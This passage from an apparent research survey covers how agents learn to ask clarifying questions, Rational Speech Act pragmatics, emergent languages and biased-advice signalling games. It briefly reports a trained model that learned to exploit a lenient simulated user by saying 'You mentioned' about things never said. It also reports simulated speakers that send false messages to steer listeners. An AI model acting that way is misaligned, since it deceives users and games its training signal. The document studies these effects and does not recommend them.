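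In one case an object could be any of four types with equal probability, and the partner's weights for them were 10, 5, 1 and 1. Ruling out one of the types with weight 1 reduced the uncertainty by only about 0.03, so the robot didn't report it. Ruling out the type with weight 10 reduced it by 3.3, and identifying the object removed all 5.9. Whether the robot should report ruling out the type with weight 10 immediately or wait until it had identified the object depended on the partner's scoring rule. A partner whose score rose with the logarithm of the reduction gave a higher total for two partial reports (1.19 + 0.96) than for one complete report (1.77). A partner whose score rose with the square of the reduction gave about twice as much for the complete report as for the two partial ones.

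In that example the robot knew the weights and the scoring rule, but in other experiments it had to learn both. It began with random reports and received a noisy score for each. Over the first 20 episodes, it relied more and more on what it had learned. When Chitnis and colleagues changed the partner's preferences during training, the robot adapted after another period of exploration. All the partners were simulated, and their scores had the form the robot's model assumed, so the study shows that such learning is possible but not that people's preferences have this form.

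### One score for a whole conversation

Chitnis's robot received a score for each report, but an asker usually gets only one score, after several questions. In the restaurant example, if the asker ends up with a hot dinner, the probe, the question about the two restaurants, and any remark about the weather in between all get equal credit.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, argue that this makes plain reinforcement learning a poor way to learn which questions to ask. In their task, an assistant can ask a new user five questions about how they like things explained before it answers a medical, mathematical or everyday problem. There are 20 to 30 possible preferences per problem, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. With 20 to choose from, there are 1,860,480 possible sequences of five questions (20 × 19 × 18 × 17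 × 16). Each conversation ends with a single score for how well the reply suited the user, which doesn't show which questions were useful.

Their alternative, CAPE, first learns which preferences tend to go together from complete records of many users' preferences. With a new user, it asks a question and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as the asker did after the probe. It then uses the correlations to predict preferences it never asked about. For example, CAPE next asks about formal definitions if the user strongly dislikes a conversational tone, and about humour if the user likes one.

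Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with an eight-billion-parameter language model that they trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that makes several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the others. On a scale where 0 is a reply that ignores the user's preferences and 100 is a reply written with full knowledge of them, CAPE averaged 80.8 and the GRPO model 68.5. When two users answered the same question differently, CAPE's next question differed in 39 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of problem, compared with 0 to 28 per cent for the GRPO model. On the mathematics problems, the GRPO model asked every user the same questions in the same order.

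An assistant that asked nothing and assumed average preferences would have scored about 75.5, better than the trained model and only 5 points behind CAPE. CAPE did almost as well when it chose its questions at random, needing about one extra question to catch up. Most of its advantage therefore came from knowing in advance how preferences go together, which the trained model had to learn from final scores. Bose and colleagues say that a cleaner test would give the reinforcement learner the same knowledge and a reward after every question, but they leave that for future work.

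Several groups have tried rewarding agents for individual questions. *ECHO* (2026) rewards each question according to how much the answer reduces the agent's uncertainty at that moment, and its agent did better than agents trained by GRPO. If the model in training measures the uncertainty, the measure changes as the model learns, so *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a frozen reference model instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may gather too little information if the reward is weak and ask too many questions if it is strong.

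In *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), another language model graded each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and clarity, without considering whether the task succeeded. The success rate on tasks such as booking a train rose from 25.63 to 46.17 per cent.

Rewards of this kind make learning easier, but they can reward the wrong thing. An asker that is rewarded for every bit it learns about a local would gain as much from learning the local's favourite colour as from learning whether the local likes hot food, unless the designer specifies which uncertainty counts.

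### Patient and impatient users

Under some conditions, an assistant can learn to ask good questions from a single final score. In an October 2026 study, M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed 1 to 15 details from each. They gave the shortened request to an assistant, Qwen3-8B, which could question a simulated user who knew the full description. The assistant then wrote its own description, and its only reward was the share of the missing details it included.

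Some simulated users were patient and answered every question. Others were impatient and could stop at any point, which became more likely as the conversation went on. In the main test, with patient users and one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details. The assistant trained with patient users recovered 78.2 per cent, and the one trained with impatient users recovered 76.4 per cent. When the three models could not ask questions, they recovered only 14 to 18 per cent, so the improvement came from asking questions, not from better guessing.

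M R and colleagues did not compare their method with one like CAPE, but differences in set-up may explain why a final score worked for them. Their score rose with every detail recovered, whereas the answer to most questions in the CAPE task was "I don't have a strong preference". They also compared 32 attempts at each request during training, while Bose and colleagues compared 8.

Training an assistant with impatient users gave it no advantage with such users. In the main test, it recovered 65.9 per cent of the details when the user was impatient, while the assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1 per cent. Both assistants also did worse when they could decide when to stop, generally asking fewer questions and recovering 7 to 13 percentage points less.

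M R and colleagues then ran a test with 76 people and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they liked, up to 15. The assistant trained on patient users moved the final description about twice as far towards the reference description as the untrained model did, and the image about twice as far towards the photograph. Participants answered 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90 and took 440 seconds instead of 534, although the questions and answers were longer.

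The simulation had not predicted that people would answer fewer questions from the better assistant. M R and colleagues had drawn each impatient simulated user's limit at random before the conversation, so the quality of the questions could not affect it. They suspect that people stop once they feel they have said what matters. The test was limited because participants could look at the photograph throughout, which kept their wishes clear and unchanged, and because the researchers measured similarity to the reference rather than people's satisfaction.

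### What simulated users cannot show

An agent that trains with simulated users learns the simulator's version of P(*a* | *m*, *t*), and it can exploit differences between the simulator and real people. Bose and colleagues saw this when they trained a model with a cooperative simulated user who elaborated on each answer. The model learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these false claims, so nothing in training discouraged them. For their main tests, they used a simulated user who answered briefly and volunteered nothing.

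Simulated users also behave differently from people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), they disclosed more about themselves than real users did and were easier to satisfy. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they were more polite, asked more questions, and simulated speakers of African American Vernacular English especially poorly. An assistant trained on such users has little practice with listeners who reveal little, and may serve some groups worse than others. These faults don't always show in the final score. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated user that leaks information, invents facts or stops early changes the task even if the reward stays the same.

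In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 per cent of 312 judgements, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the annotators were judging whether a user sounded human in a finished transcript, while training depends on how the simulated user responds to questions that nobody has asked a real person.

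A more direct check is to change the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained with language models playing users to one trained with a simulator tuned on real users' messages. The first group's performance dropped sharply with the tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing models. The same gap appeared when people used the assistants, so testing with unfamiliar simulators may reveal weaknesses before a trial with people.

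## Choosing words by predicting the listener's response

An agent that learns from practice has to send a message many times before it can tell how listeners respond to it. If it already knows what the words mean, it can predict some responses without this practice. It works out what a listener who took each message literally would do, and picks a message with a good predicted response. The listener can use pragmatic inference to reason back from the message to why the speaker chose it.

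The cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put this reasoning into formulas in 2012 as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. They built on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners expect speakers to be helpful. According to *TRACE* (2026), RSA is still the dominant approach in computational work on how speakers refer to things.

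### Three steps of reasoning

Ohmer, König and Franke (2020), in *Reinforcement of Semantic Representations in Pragmatic Agents*, give the model's three formulas:

Literal listener: L₀(*s* | *m*) ∝ ⟦*m*⟧(*s*) × P(*s*)

Speaker: S₁(*m* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*s* | *m*) − C(*m*)])

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*s* | *m*) ∝ S₁(*m* | *s*) × P(*s*)

Here *s* is what the speaker wants to convey, and P(*s*) is its probability before any message. The term ⟦*m*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the message *m* is true of *s* and 0 if it isn't. C(*m*) is the effort of sending *m*, and the speaker's rationality, α, sets how strongly the speaker prefers better messages. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

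Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square lie on a table, each equally likely to be the target. The speaker may use one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and picks the blue square half the time.

When all words have equal costs and the speaker's rationality is 1, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of finding the target. For the blue circle, "circle" gives a chance of 1 and "blue" a chance of ½, so the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good.

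| Word | Target: blue square | Target: blue circle | Target: green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "circle" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener reads along the row for "blue". The speaker says "blue" half the time when referring to the blue square and a third of the time when referring to the blue circle, so the probability of the blue square is ½ / (½ + ⅓), or 60 per cent. The listener favours the blue square because the speaker did not choose "circle".

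How much the listener learns depends on the speaker's rationality, the number of rounds of reasoning and the cost of each word. Raising the rationality from 1 to 5, the value Ohmer and colleagues used, raises the 60 per cent to 94. If the rationality stays at 1, another round of reasoning, in which a speaker plans for the pragmatic listener and a new listener reasons about that speaker, raises the 60 per cent only to 64. Equal costs have no effect, but unequal costs can remove the inference. If only "circle" has a cost, of log 2 (about 0.69), a speaker with a rationality of 1 uses "blue" and "circle" equally often for the blue circle, and the listener's probability returns to 50 per cent.

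The urn agents earlier had to build a code from nothing, but RSA agents start with the meanings of the words and use the context to narrow them. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) notes that analysing a signalling game means finding strategies in equilibrium, whereas RSA is a sequence of belief updates. These updates require a list of every meaning the speaker might intend and every message it might have sent instead. With four words the list is short, but in a natural language it is endless, so programs that use RSA have to approximate the list with a limited set of candidates.

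### Believing the truth and acting well

The RSA speaker aims to make the listener believe what is true. This goal doesn't suit a local directing a hungry visitor. "The restaurant on the left has a green door" may remove as much uncertainty about the town as "the restaurant on the left serves hot food", but only the second helps the visitor choose where to eat.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, compared three goals that a cooperative speaker might have. A belief speaker maximizes the log of the probability that the listener gives to the true state of the world, as in standard RSA. An action speaker picks out the best option and maximizes the log of the probability that the listener chooses it. A combined speaker maximizes the listener's average reward,

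Σ P(*a* | *m*) × R(*a*),

summed over the options *a*. This is the value Q(*m*) of a message again, with the listener's reward as the speaker's own.

An ordinary referential game does not distinguish the three, because only one object earns a reward and a listener who knows which one it is will pick it. Sumers and colleagues therefore gave every object a value. The nine objects came in three colours and three shapes, and each object's value was the sum of its colour's and its shape's. Green was worth 2 and circles 1, so a green circle was worth 3. The speaker knew all the values and could send one message, true or false, that gave a value to one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". The listener believed it and chose from three of the nine objects, favouring those that now looked best. Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 possible sets of three objects.

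| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Average reward in the set at hand | Average reward over all 84 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The belief speaker sent true messages at random, including many about features that made no difference to the choice. The action speaker exaggerated. If a circle was the best of the three objects, it might report that circles were worth 2, which made the listener more likely to take the circle now but misled it about circles later. The last column shows that a listener who used the action speaker's message to choose from other sets earned less than one who had heard a random true message.

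The combined speaker sent nearly as many false messages, but it also took into account how bad the other options were. In a set that included a red circle and a blue square, the action speaker got the listener to take the red circle, the best choice, 74 per cent of the time. The combined speaker did so only 63 per cent of the time, but it steered the listener away from the blue square, and its average reward was slightly higher (0.482 against 0.456).

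The speakers lied mostly because they considered only one set of objects at a time. When Sumers and colleagues had them choose a message for all nine objects at once, the action speaker's average over the 84 sets rose to 0.75 and the combined speaker's to 0.95. The action speaker still focused on the green circle, so its advice was poor for sets without one. A perfectly rational combined speaker always sent "green is worth 2", which is true, and scored 1.28. Its goal doesn't reward honesty in itself, but the true message scored best because the listener would use it in many situations.

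People seem to value honesty more than these speakers do. In a later experiment by the same group, participants regularly sent a true message when a false one would have earned the listener more. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) puts language models in the speaker's role in the same kind of game, where a false message can be more helpful than a true one.

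### Instructions and descriptions

A local can tell a visitor "Go to the left one" or "Around here, the places with a chimney serve hot food". Suppose the visitor will eat in *H* towns, each with two restaurants, and can pick out the one with a chimney nine times in ten. The instruction gives a certain hot dinner tonight and an even chance of one in each later town, or 1 + ½(*H* − 1) hot dinners on average. The description gives 0.9*H*. The instruction is better for one evening (1 against 0.9) but already worse for two (1.5 against 1.8).

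Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, call *H* the speaker's horizon. Their speaker weighs the listener's reward now against its average reward in situations nobody can foresee:

U(*m*) = (1/*H*) × U_now(*m*) + (1 − 1/*H*) × U_later(*m*)

The nine objects were mushrooms of three colours and three patterns, which grew in patches of three. In simulations, instructions earned the highest possible average reward, 1.75, when the listener would visit only one patch. Descriptions did better as the horizon, the number of patches the listener would visit, grew longer. In one patch, the best mushroom was a spotted red one. A speaker with a short horizon told the listener to take it, a speaker with a longer one warned that blue was bad, and a speaker with a very long one said that green was good, although this did not help in the current patch. The message about green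 earns more in the long run. A patch contains a spotted red mushroom only one time in three, so the instruction to take it earns about 0.25 per future patch, while knowing that green is good earns about 1.3.

A listener can also infer the speaker's horizon from the kind of message. An instruction suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present patch, so the listener should be careful about applying it elsewhere. A description suggests a longer horizon. The pragmatic listener of Sumers and colleagues gives each possible horizon a probability and infers the speaker's values and horizon together from one message.

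They tested this with messages from 99 people who played mushroom guides. Each guide advised 28 tourists by choosing instructions or descriptions from menus. A tourist's horizon, the number of patches they were going to visit, was one, two or four. Most guides preferred instructions for tourists with a horizon of one and descriptions for the rest. A literal listener who acted on these messages earned 0.79 per future patch, and a listener who inferred the horizon earned 0.94. That was slightly more than a listener who knew the true horizon earned (0.93), because people did not follow the theory exactly. Listeners who assumed the same horizon for everybody earned 0.83 and 0.91.

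A listener can misread advice by assuming too much about the speaker. In simulations for *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), Sumers and colleagues paired a speaker who cared only about the present patch with a listener who assumed a long horizon. The listener read general lessons into advice that contained none and did worse than a literal listener. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon was more cautious and avoided this mistake.

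The wording of a request also conveys preferences. A traveller could call the same flight "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". The first suggests that the airline matters and leaves open whether the traveller would rather pay less. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a listener that assumes a speaker wants both to get the right flight now and to describe their general preferences. They collected 2,568 messages from pairs of people who played 813 flight-booking games, and set aside 91 of the games for testing. In new situations, the listener chose the best flight 12 per cent more accurately, in relative terms, than models that used the messages only to identify a flight.

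### Adding the reasoning to emergent languages

RSA assumes that words already have meanings, so it is unclear whether this kind of reasoning helps agents that have to invent their own code and, if it does, at what stage.

Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, added pragmatic reasoning after the agents had developed a code. They trained a speaker and a listener on a referential game with two pictures of coloured objects, then froze both networks. The code mostly described colour. The pair succeeded in 90.1 per cent of test rounds, but in only 53.0 per cent of the 200 or so hardest, where the two objects had the same or similar colours. Kang and colleagues then let the agents reason about each other, starting from the frozen networks. In the first test, each agent used an exact copy of its partner's network. In the second,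 each used a model that it had trained to imitate its partner over 100,000 rounds, and that model's outputs were about 97 per cent similar to the partner's.

| Correct choices in the hardest rounds | Exact copy of partner | Learned imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the speaker reasons | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Both reason by RSA | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| Both reason by iterated best response | 80.6% | 68.6% |
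| Both search for an equilibrium, with shared tie-breaking rules | 94.0% | 69.9% |

Reasoning by the speaker alone barely helped, because the listener responded in much the same way to every message the speaker could choose. RSA did no better. Iterated best response follows the same steps as RSA, but the agent picks its single best option at each step. The most successful method listed the pairs of strategies that would make every message unambiguous and chose among them by rules that both agents knew beforehand. With this method, the speaker began using messages it had neglected. For example, the trained speaker had sent *okccc* for nearly all yellow and white objects, but now it sent *okdcc* for some of the white ones.

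Kang and colleagues describe this method and iterated best response as fairly robust to an imperfect model of the partner, but in the table a discrepancy of about 3 per cent in the model removed more than half of the best method's advantage over guessing, which gives 50 per cent.

Kang and colleagues also tried the idea in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where three allied units share what they observe. What a unit observes seldom changes much from one moment to the next, so it can send only the difference from what its allies would expect, and they can add the expected part back. When the researchers randomly deleted parts of the messages, the allies won more often with this scheme than with ordinary messages, and the advantage grew with the share deleted. This is a weaker test of reasoning than the referential game, because the researchers worked out the scheme in advance and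 gave it to both speaker and listener.

The method in which only the speaker reasons weighs how natural a message is for the speaker against how well the listener would understand it. *CRAFT* (2026) uses a similar rule for language models. A model's chance of sending a message is proportional to the probability that it would write the message anyway, multiplied by the probability that a modelled listener would recover the intended meaning. *CRAFT* applies this to several speakers who each hold part of the information. It also cites Nguyen (2024), who found that training a language model on human ratings fits the same formula, with the learned scores replacing the listener term. If so, a chatbot that learns from pooled ratings chooses its words for one listener made up of all the raters. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports another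 use of RSA with language models, in the party game Wavelength, where a player gives a clue to a point on a scale.

In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) trained a speaker that predicted how each possible message would change the listener's beliefs before sending one. They trained the agents in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned, so neither had to adapt to a partner that was also changing. In some of the games the candidates were sets of numbers, such as (1,2,3,9), (1,2,4), (2,3) and (3,4,5), and the speaker could send one message. Suppose each message stands for a number. Only the first set contains 9 and only the last contains 5, so a helpful speaker would send 9 for the first and 5 for the last. Three of the four sets contain 3, but a listener who knows how the speaker chooses can rule out the first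 and last on receiving 3, which leaves (2,3).

With four candidate sets of numbers, these agents chose correctly in 98.9 per cent of games. The method of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, whose speaker sees all the candidates but does not model the listener, reached 96.8 per cent, and a method whose speaker sees only the target reached 79.1. With seven sets the figures were 93.2, 80.8 and 64.2 per cent, so reasoning about the partner helped more when there were more candidates. During training, however, the listener reported its actual beliefs to the speaker after every message, which an unfamiliar partner would not do. The agents did worst on games that needed several rounds of elimination, which were rare in training.

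In the experiments of Ohmer and colleagues, each agent learned from reward a table of how well each message fitted each situation. Some agents used their tables literally, and others applied RSA reasoning to them. The experiments tested listeners for mutual exclusivity, the tendency of children who know the name of one of two objects to attach an unfamiliar name to the other. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 means that the listener always connects new words with new things, listeners who learned an existing code scored 0 if they were literal and 1 if they reasoned. When pairs invented their own code, the literal pairs scored below chance (from −0.11 to −2.00) and the reasoning pairs scored from 0.84 to 0.99.

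The cause is how the agents learn. When a literal listener succeeds with a word, it updates only the table entries for that word. A reasoning listener compares the word with the alternatives, so a success changes the whole table and strengthens the links between the remaining words and the remaining situations. The reasoning agents also learned faster, especially when some situations were much more common than others, as they are in real language. However, an explicit table becomes hard to use with many situations, and the method needs a way to recognize that a situation is new.

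Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, asked what kind of vocabulary emerges when agents use words only in context. Their speaker and listener saw two similar objects from the same photograph, such as two baseball players, and the speaker had to indicate one. The researchers trained 270 pairs of agents with different mixtures of three goals: success at the task, messages from which the listener could reconstruct the object without the context, and a simple code. They then compared each vocabulary with the names English speakers had given the same objects.

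Pairs trained for task success alone picked the right object 95 per cent of the time, but their vocabulary was far from English, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is identical and 1 is unrelated. The closest match to English, at 0.55, came from a mixture with 98 per cent of the weight on reconstruction, 1.5 per cent on simplicity and 0.5 per cent on the task. These pairs used about as many words as the English speakers did, but they picked the right object only 72 per cent of the time. The agents never saw an English word, though the researchers used English to choose the best mixture. On this evidence, pressure to succeed in context produces words that work in context, but words with a stable general meaning need some further pressure. By contrast, the agents in *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) first learn a set of colour words and then play a referential game for reward, which shows how an existing vocabulary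 changes with use.

### When partners reason to different depths

Take the blue square, the blue circle and the green square again. Suppose one speaker picks any true word at random and another always picks the word that is clearest to a literal listener. A literal listener guesses among the objects a word fits. A reasoning listener assumes a careful speaker, so it takes both "blue" and "square" to mean the blue square. The average success rates are:

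| Speaker | Literal listener | Reasoning listener |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any true word | 67% | 67% |
| Picks the clearest word | 83% | 100% |

The listener gains from reasoning about the speaker's choice of words only if the speaker chose them carefully. With the careless speaker, the reasoning listener succeeds as often as the literal listener, but all its mistakes happen when the speaker means the blue circle or the green square.

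Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, ran a larger version with pictures of coloured shapes, where a message could name the colour, the shape or both. One speaker planned for a literal listener. The other planned for a listener who reasons, so it used a single word more often. When there were five pictures to choose from, the first speaker used 1.24 words on average and the second used 1.09.

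Naszádi and colleagues expected partners with matching depths of reasoning to do best. They first took a listener that had learned its vocabulary literally and tested it with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy with the terse speaker from 80.5 to 81.2 per cent. Accuracy was higher with the explicit speaker, and reasoning made almost no difference there (85.5 and 85.6 per cent). The listener understood the words imperfectly, so a second word gave it another chance to find the target.

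The same held while the listeners were learning. Literal learners reached 80.7 per cent accuracy after learning from the explicit speaker and 79.1 after the terse one, while reasoning learners reached 84.8 and 83.2. Depth of reasoning did matter in one respect, as a learner that reasoned about the terse speaker did at least as well as a literal learner with the explicit one, so reasoning made up for the shorter messages. The speakers knew the true vocabulary and never adjusted to the listener, unlike people, who adjust when they notice that a partner is not following. Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort of longer messages, which a terse speaker saves.

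A speaker that doesn't know how deeply the listener reasons can average over the possibilities. Suppose the target is the blue square, and the listener reasons with probability *p* and otherwise picks correctly half the time when it hears "blue". The word "blue" then succeeds with probability *p* + ½(1 − *p*), while "blue square" always succeeds but carries an extra penalty *c*, measured as a fraction of the reward. The longer message is better if *c* is less than ½(1 − *p*). If the listener is equally likely to reason or not, the second word is worth adding when its penalty is less than a quarter of the reward.

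### Equilibria near a default meaning

Depth is awkward for RSA in another way, because its predictions depend on where the reasoning starts and how many rounds it runs. Jacob, Farina and Andreas, in *Regularized Conventions*, replace the rounds with a goal. Speaker and listener look for an equilibrium that makes communication succeed without straying far from the words' default meanings. Each agent maximizes

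expected success − λ × D(its strategy ‖ default use),

where D measures how far the agent's way of using or reading words departs from the default, and λ is the penalty for departing. The speaker also pays for costly messages.

The example with three objects and four words shows why the second term is necessary. There are 24 ways to give each object its own word (4 × 3 × 2). Any of them would work perfectly if both agents used it, even one in which "green" means the blue circle. Only four use only words that are true of their objects. Staying close to the defaults therefore removes most of the arbitrary codes that caused problems for agents trained in self-play. Some ambiguity remains, because "square" means the blue square in one of the four and the green square in another.

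Jacob and colleagues compared their equilibrium model with RSA on people's judgements of what a speaker probably meant in four small referential games. With each model at its best settings, the literal listener's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the judgements, RSA's 0.95 and the equilibrium model's 0.96. These results strongly support some kind of reasoning about the speaker but hardly distinguish between RSA and the equilibrium model. In a game where people described one of three colours to a partner, all three models performed almost equally. The literal listener identified 83.3 per cent of the colours, RSA 83.4 and the equilibrium model 83.6. That literal listener was a neural network trained on people's descriptions and shown all three colours, so it may already have learned much of the effect of context.

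### What the formulas assume about a stranger

A common criticism of RSA is that it explains only how to talk to a listener one already knows. The speaker's formula includes a literal listener, L₀, which the speaker models using its own understanding of the words. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge in their mushroom study that most RSA models, including theirs, assume the words' meanings are common knowledge. Agents that trained together can rely on this assumption, but the 3 per cent discrepancy in Kang and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the assumption is only nearly true.

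With a stranger, more reasoning doesn't repair the error, because every later step builds on the first. Suppose the speaker says "blue" for the blue square, expecting the listener to notice that the speaker did not say "circle". If the listener believes that the speaker knows no word for circles, "blue" is the only word the speaker could have used for the blue circle, but it had two words for the blue square. The listener's probability for the blue square is then ½ / (½ + 1), or 33 per cent, instead of the 60 per cent the speaker expected. Both agents have reasoned correctly, but the listener is worse off than if it had taken the word literally.

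Speakers who choose words to influence the listener's actions also assume that they know what the listener wants. The mushroom guides knew the value of every mushroom and could assume that the tourists wanted valuable ones. A local who sends a visitor to the restaurant on the left has to guess whether the visitor likes hot food.

A speaker can still use the formulas when it is uncertain about the listener's depth, vocabulary or taste. It can average over the possibilities, as it does with a listener of unknown depth, treat the vocabulary itself as uncertain, or learn a separate model of each listener. But the formulas do not supply the probabilities for that average. In a town where "hot" means spicy, a visitor who wants warm food and asks "Which one serves hot food?" gets a truthful answer to a different question, and can discover the misunderstanding only from the local's responses or the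 food itself.

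## Requests and advice when interests differ

A listener can understand every word and still not do what the speaker hoped. A local who knows what the asker means by "hot food" may refuse to help because helping takes effort, or may give advice that suits the local better than the asker.

### When a request is worth making

Suppose the asker wants a local to walk with it to the restaurant that serves hot food. The walk is worth 4 to the asker and costs the local 1, so the answer depends on how much the local cares about the asker's reward. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication Through Negotiation*, describe a simple way to give learning agents such concern: add the partner's reward, multiplied by a weight, to the agent's own. A weight of 0 makes a selfish agent, and a weight of 1 makes a prosocial agent that values both rewards equally. If *w* is the listener's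 weight, *g* the speaker's gain and *c* the listener's cost, the listener complies when

*w* × *g* > *c*.

A local with a concern of 0 compares 0 with 1 and refuses, while one with a concern of 0.5 compares 2 with 1 and agrees.

The asker can't tell which kind of local it has met, and asking lowers its reward by 1 for time and embarrassment. If *p* is the chance that the local cares, asking brings 4*p* − 1 on average, which is positive when more than one local in four cares. If only one in five does, the average is −0.2, and a learning asker will stop asking. An asker that could recognize the caring locals would ask only them and gain 3 each time.

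The asker could also try to persuade a reluctant local. The local's decision depends on how much it believes the asker would gain, so a local with a concern of 0.1 refuses a walk worth 4 to the asker but would agree to one worth 12. However, the asker loses nothing by claiming 12, and an asker who hardly needs help has the same reason to claim it, so a sensible local ignores the number. The request itself is better evidence because asking has a cost. An asker who expects a "yes" half the time asks only if its gain is more than 2, so the local can infer from the request that the gain is at least that large. Garrido-Merchán argues more generally that a suitable cost can make messages informative when they might not be otherwise.

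### Advice from a speaker with a bias

Messages that don't directly affect either agent's reward can still carry information when the agents' interests differ, as long as they don't differ too much. Suppose the asker meets a waiter from the restaurant and asks how much money to bring. The waiter knows the price of dinner, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 euros. The asker wants to bring exactly that amount, and the waiter wants the asker to bring 5 euros more, for a tip. The waiter is now the speaker and the asker is the listener.

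*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of situation, in which a speaker knows a number and a listener acts on the speaker's message. If the price is θ and the asker brings *y*, the asker's loss is (*y* − θ)² and the waiter's is (*y* − θ − *b*)². Both know the bias *b*, here 0.05, which measures how far apart their interests are.

Exact answers cannot last because, if the asker believed every figure, the waiter would add 5 euros to the price. If the asker then subtracted 5, the waiter would add 10, and so on. Vague answers can last because they make small exaggerations impossible. The waiter can only switch to the next higher message, which usually makes the asker bring far more money than even the waiter wants.

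To find the vague answers that last, divide the range of prices into *N* intervals and let the waiter report only which one contains the price. The asker's best response is to bring the midpoint. At a cut *a*ᵢ between two intervals, the waiter must find both messages equally good, or it would send the wrong one for prices near the cut. The amount the waiter wants there, *a*ᵢ + *b*, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

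*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ × [(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*,

so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* can only be as large as 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1 allows.

With a bias of 0.05, three intervals give 0.6 and four would give 1.2, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has length 0.4/3, and the cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The waiter can say "under 13 euros", "13 to 47" or "over 47", and the asker brings roughly 7, 30 or 73 euros in response. When the price is at the upper cut, the waiter would like the asker to bring roughly 52 euros, which is equally far from 30 and 73.

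The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column shows how much the asker's average loss falls, from 0 per cent if the asker hears nothing to 100 per cent if it learns the exact price.

| Bias | Messages | Cuts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
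| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Equilibria with fewer messages also exist. One of them, which economists call babbling, always exists: the waiter's words don't depend on the price, and the asker ignores them.

The waiter also loses from its own bias. An asker that responds as well as it can brings the right amount on average, so the waiter's average loss is always the asker's plus *b*². This is about 0.018 with three messages, but it would be only 0.0025 if the waiter answered exactly and the asker believed it. The waiter would therefore commit to telling the truth if it could.

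Committing in advance does not always favour honesty, though. Garrido-Merchán gives a standard example in which 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who commits to an accurate investigation gets 30 per cent of all defendants convicted. One who commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones gets 60 per cent convicted, because half of those incriminated are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold.

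### Learners that never settle

Sobel and Crawford's result concerns equilibria. Two recent studies put reinforcement learning agents into the game to see whether they get there.

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both agents learn. The speaker estimates the value of sending each message in each state, the listener estimates the value of each response to each message, and both experiment less and less over up to ten million rounds. The agents' play settled into equilibria. The messages carried less information as the bias, the gap between the agents' interests, grew. At intermediate biases, they carried as much as in the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. The paper cites laboratory experiments on the same game, however, in which human speakers conveyed more information than even the most informative equilibrium allows.

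In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a learning speaker with a listener that always knows the speaker's current code and responds optimally. The speaker uses Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action, and never fully stops experimenting.

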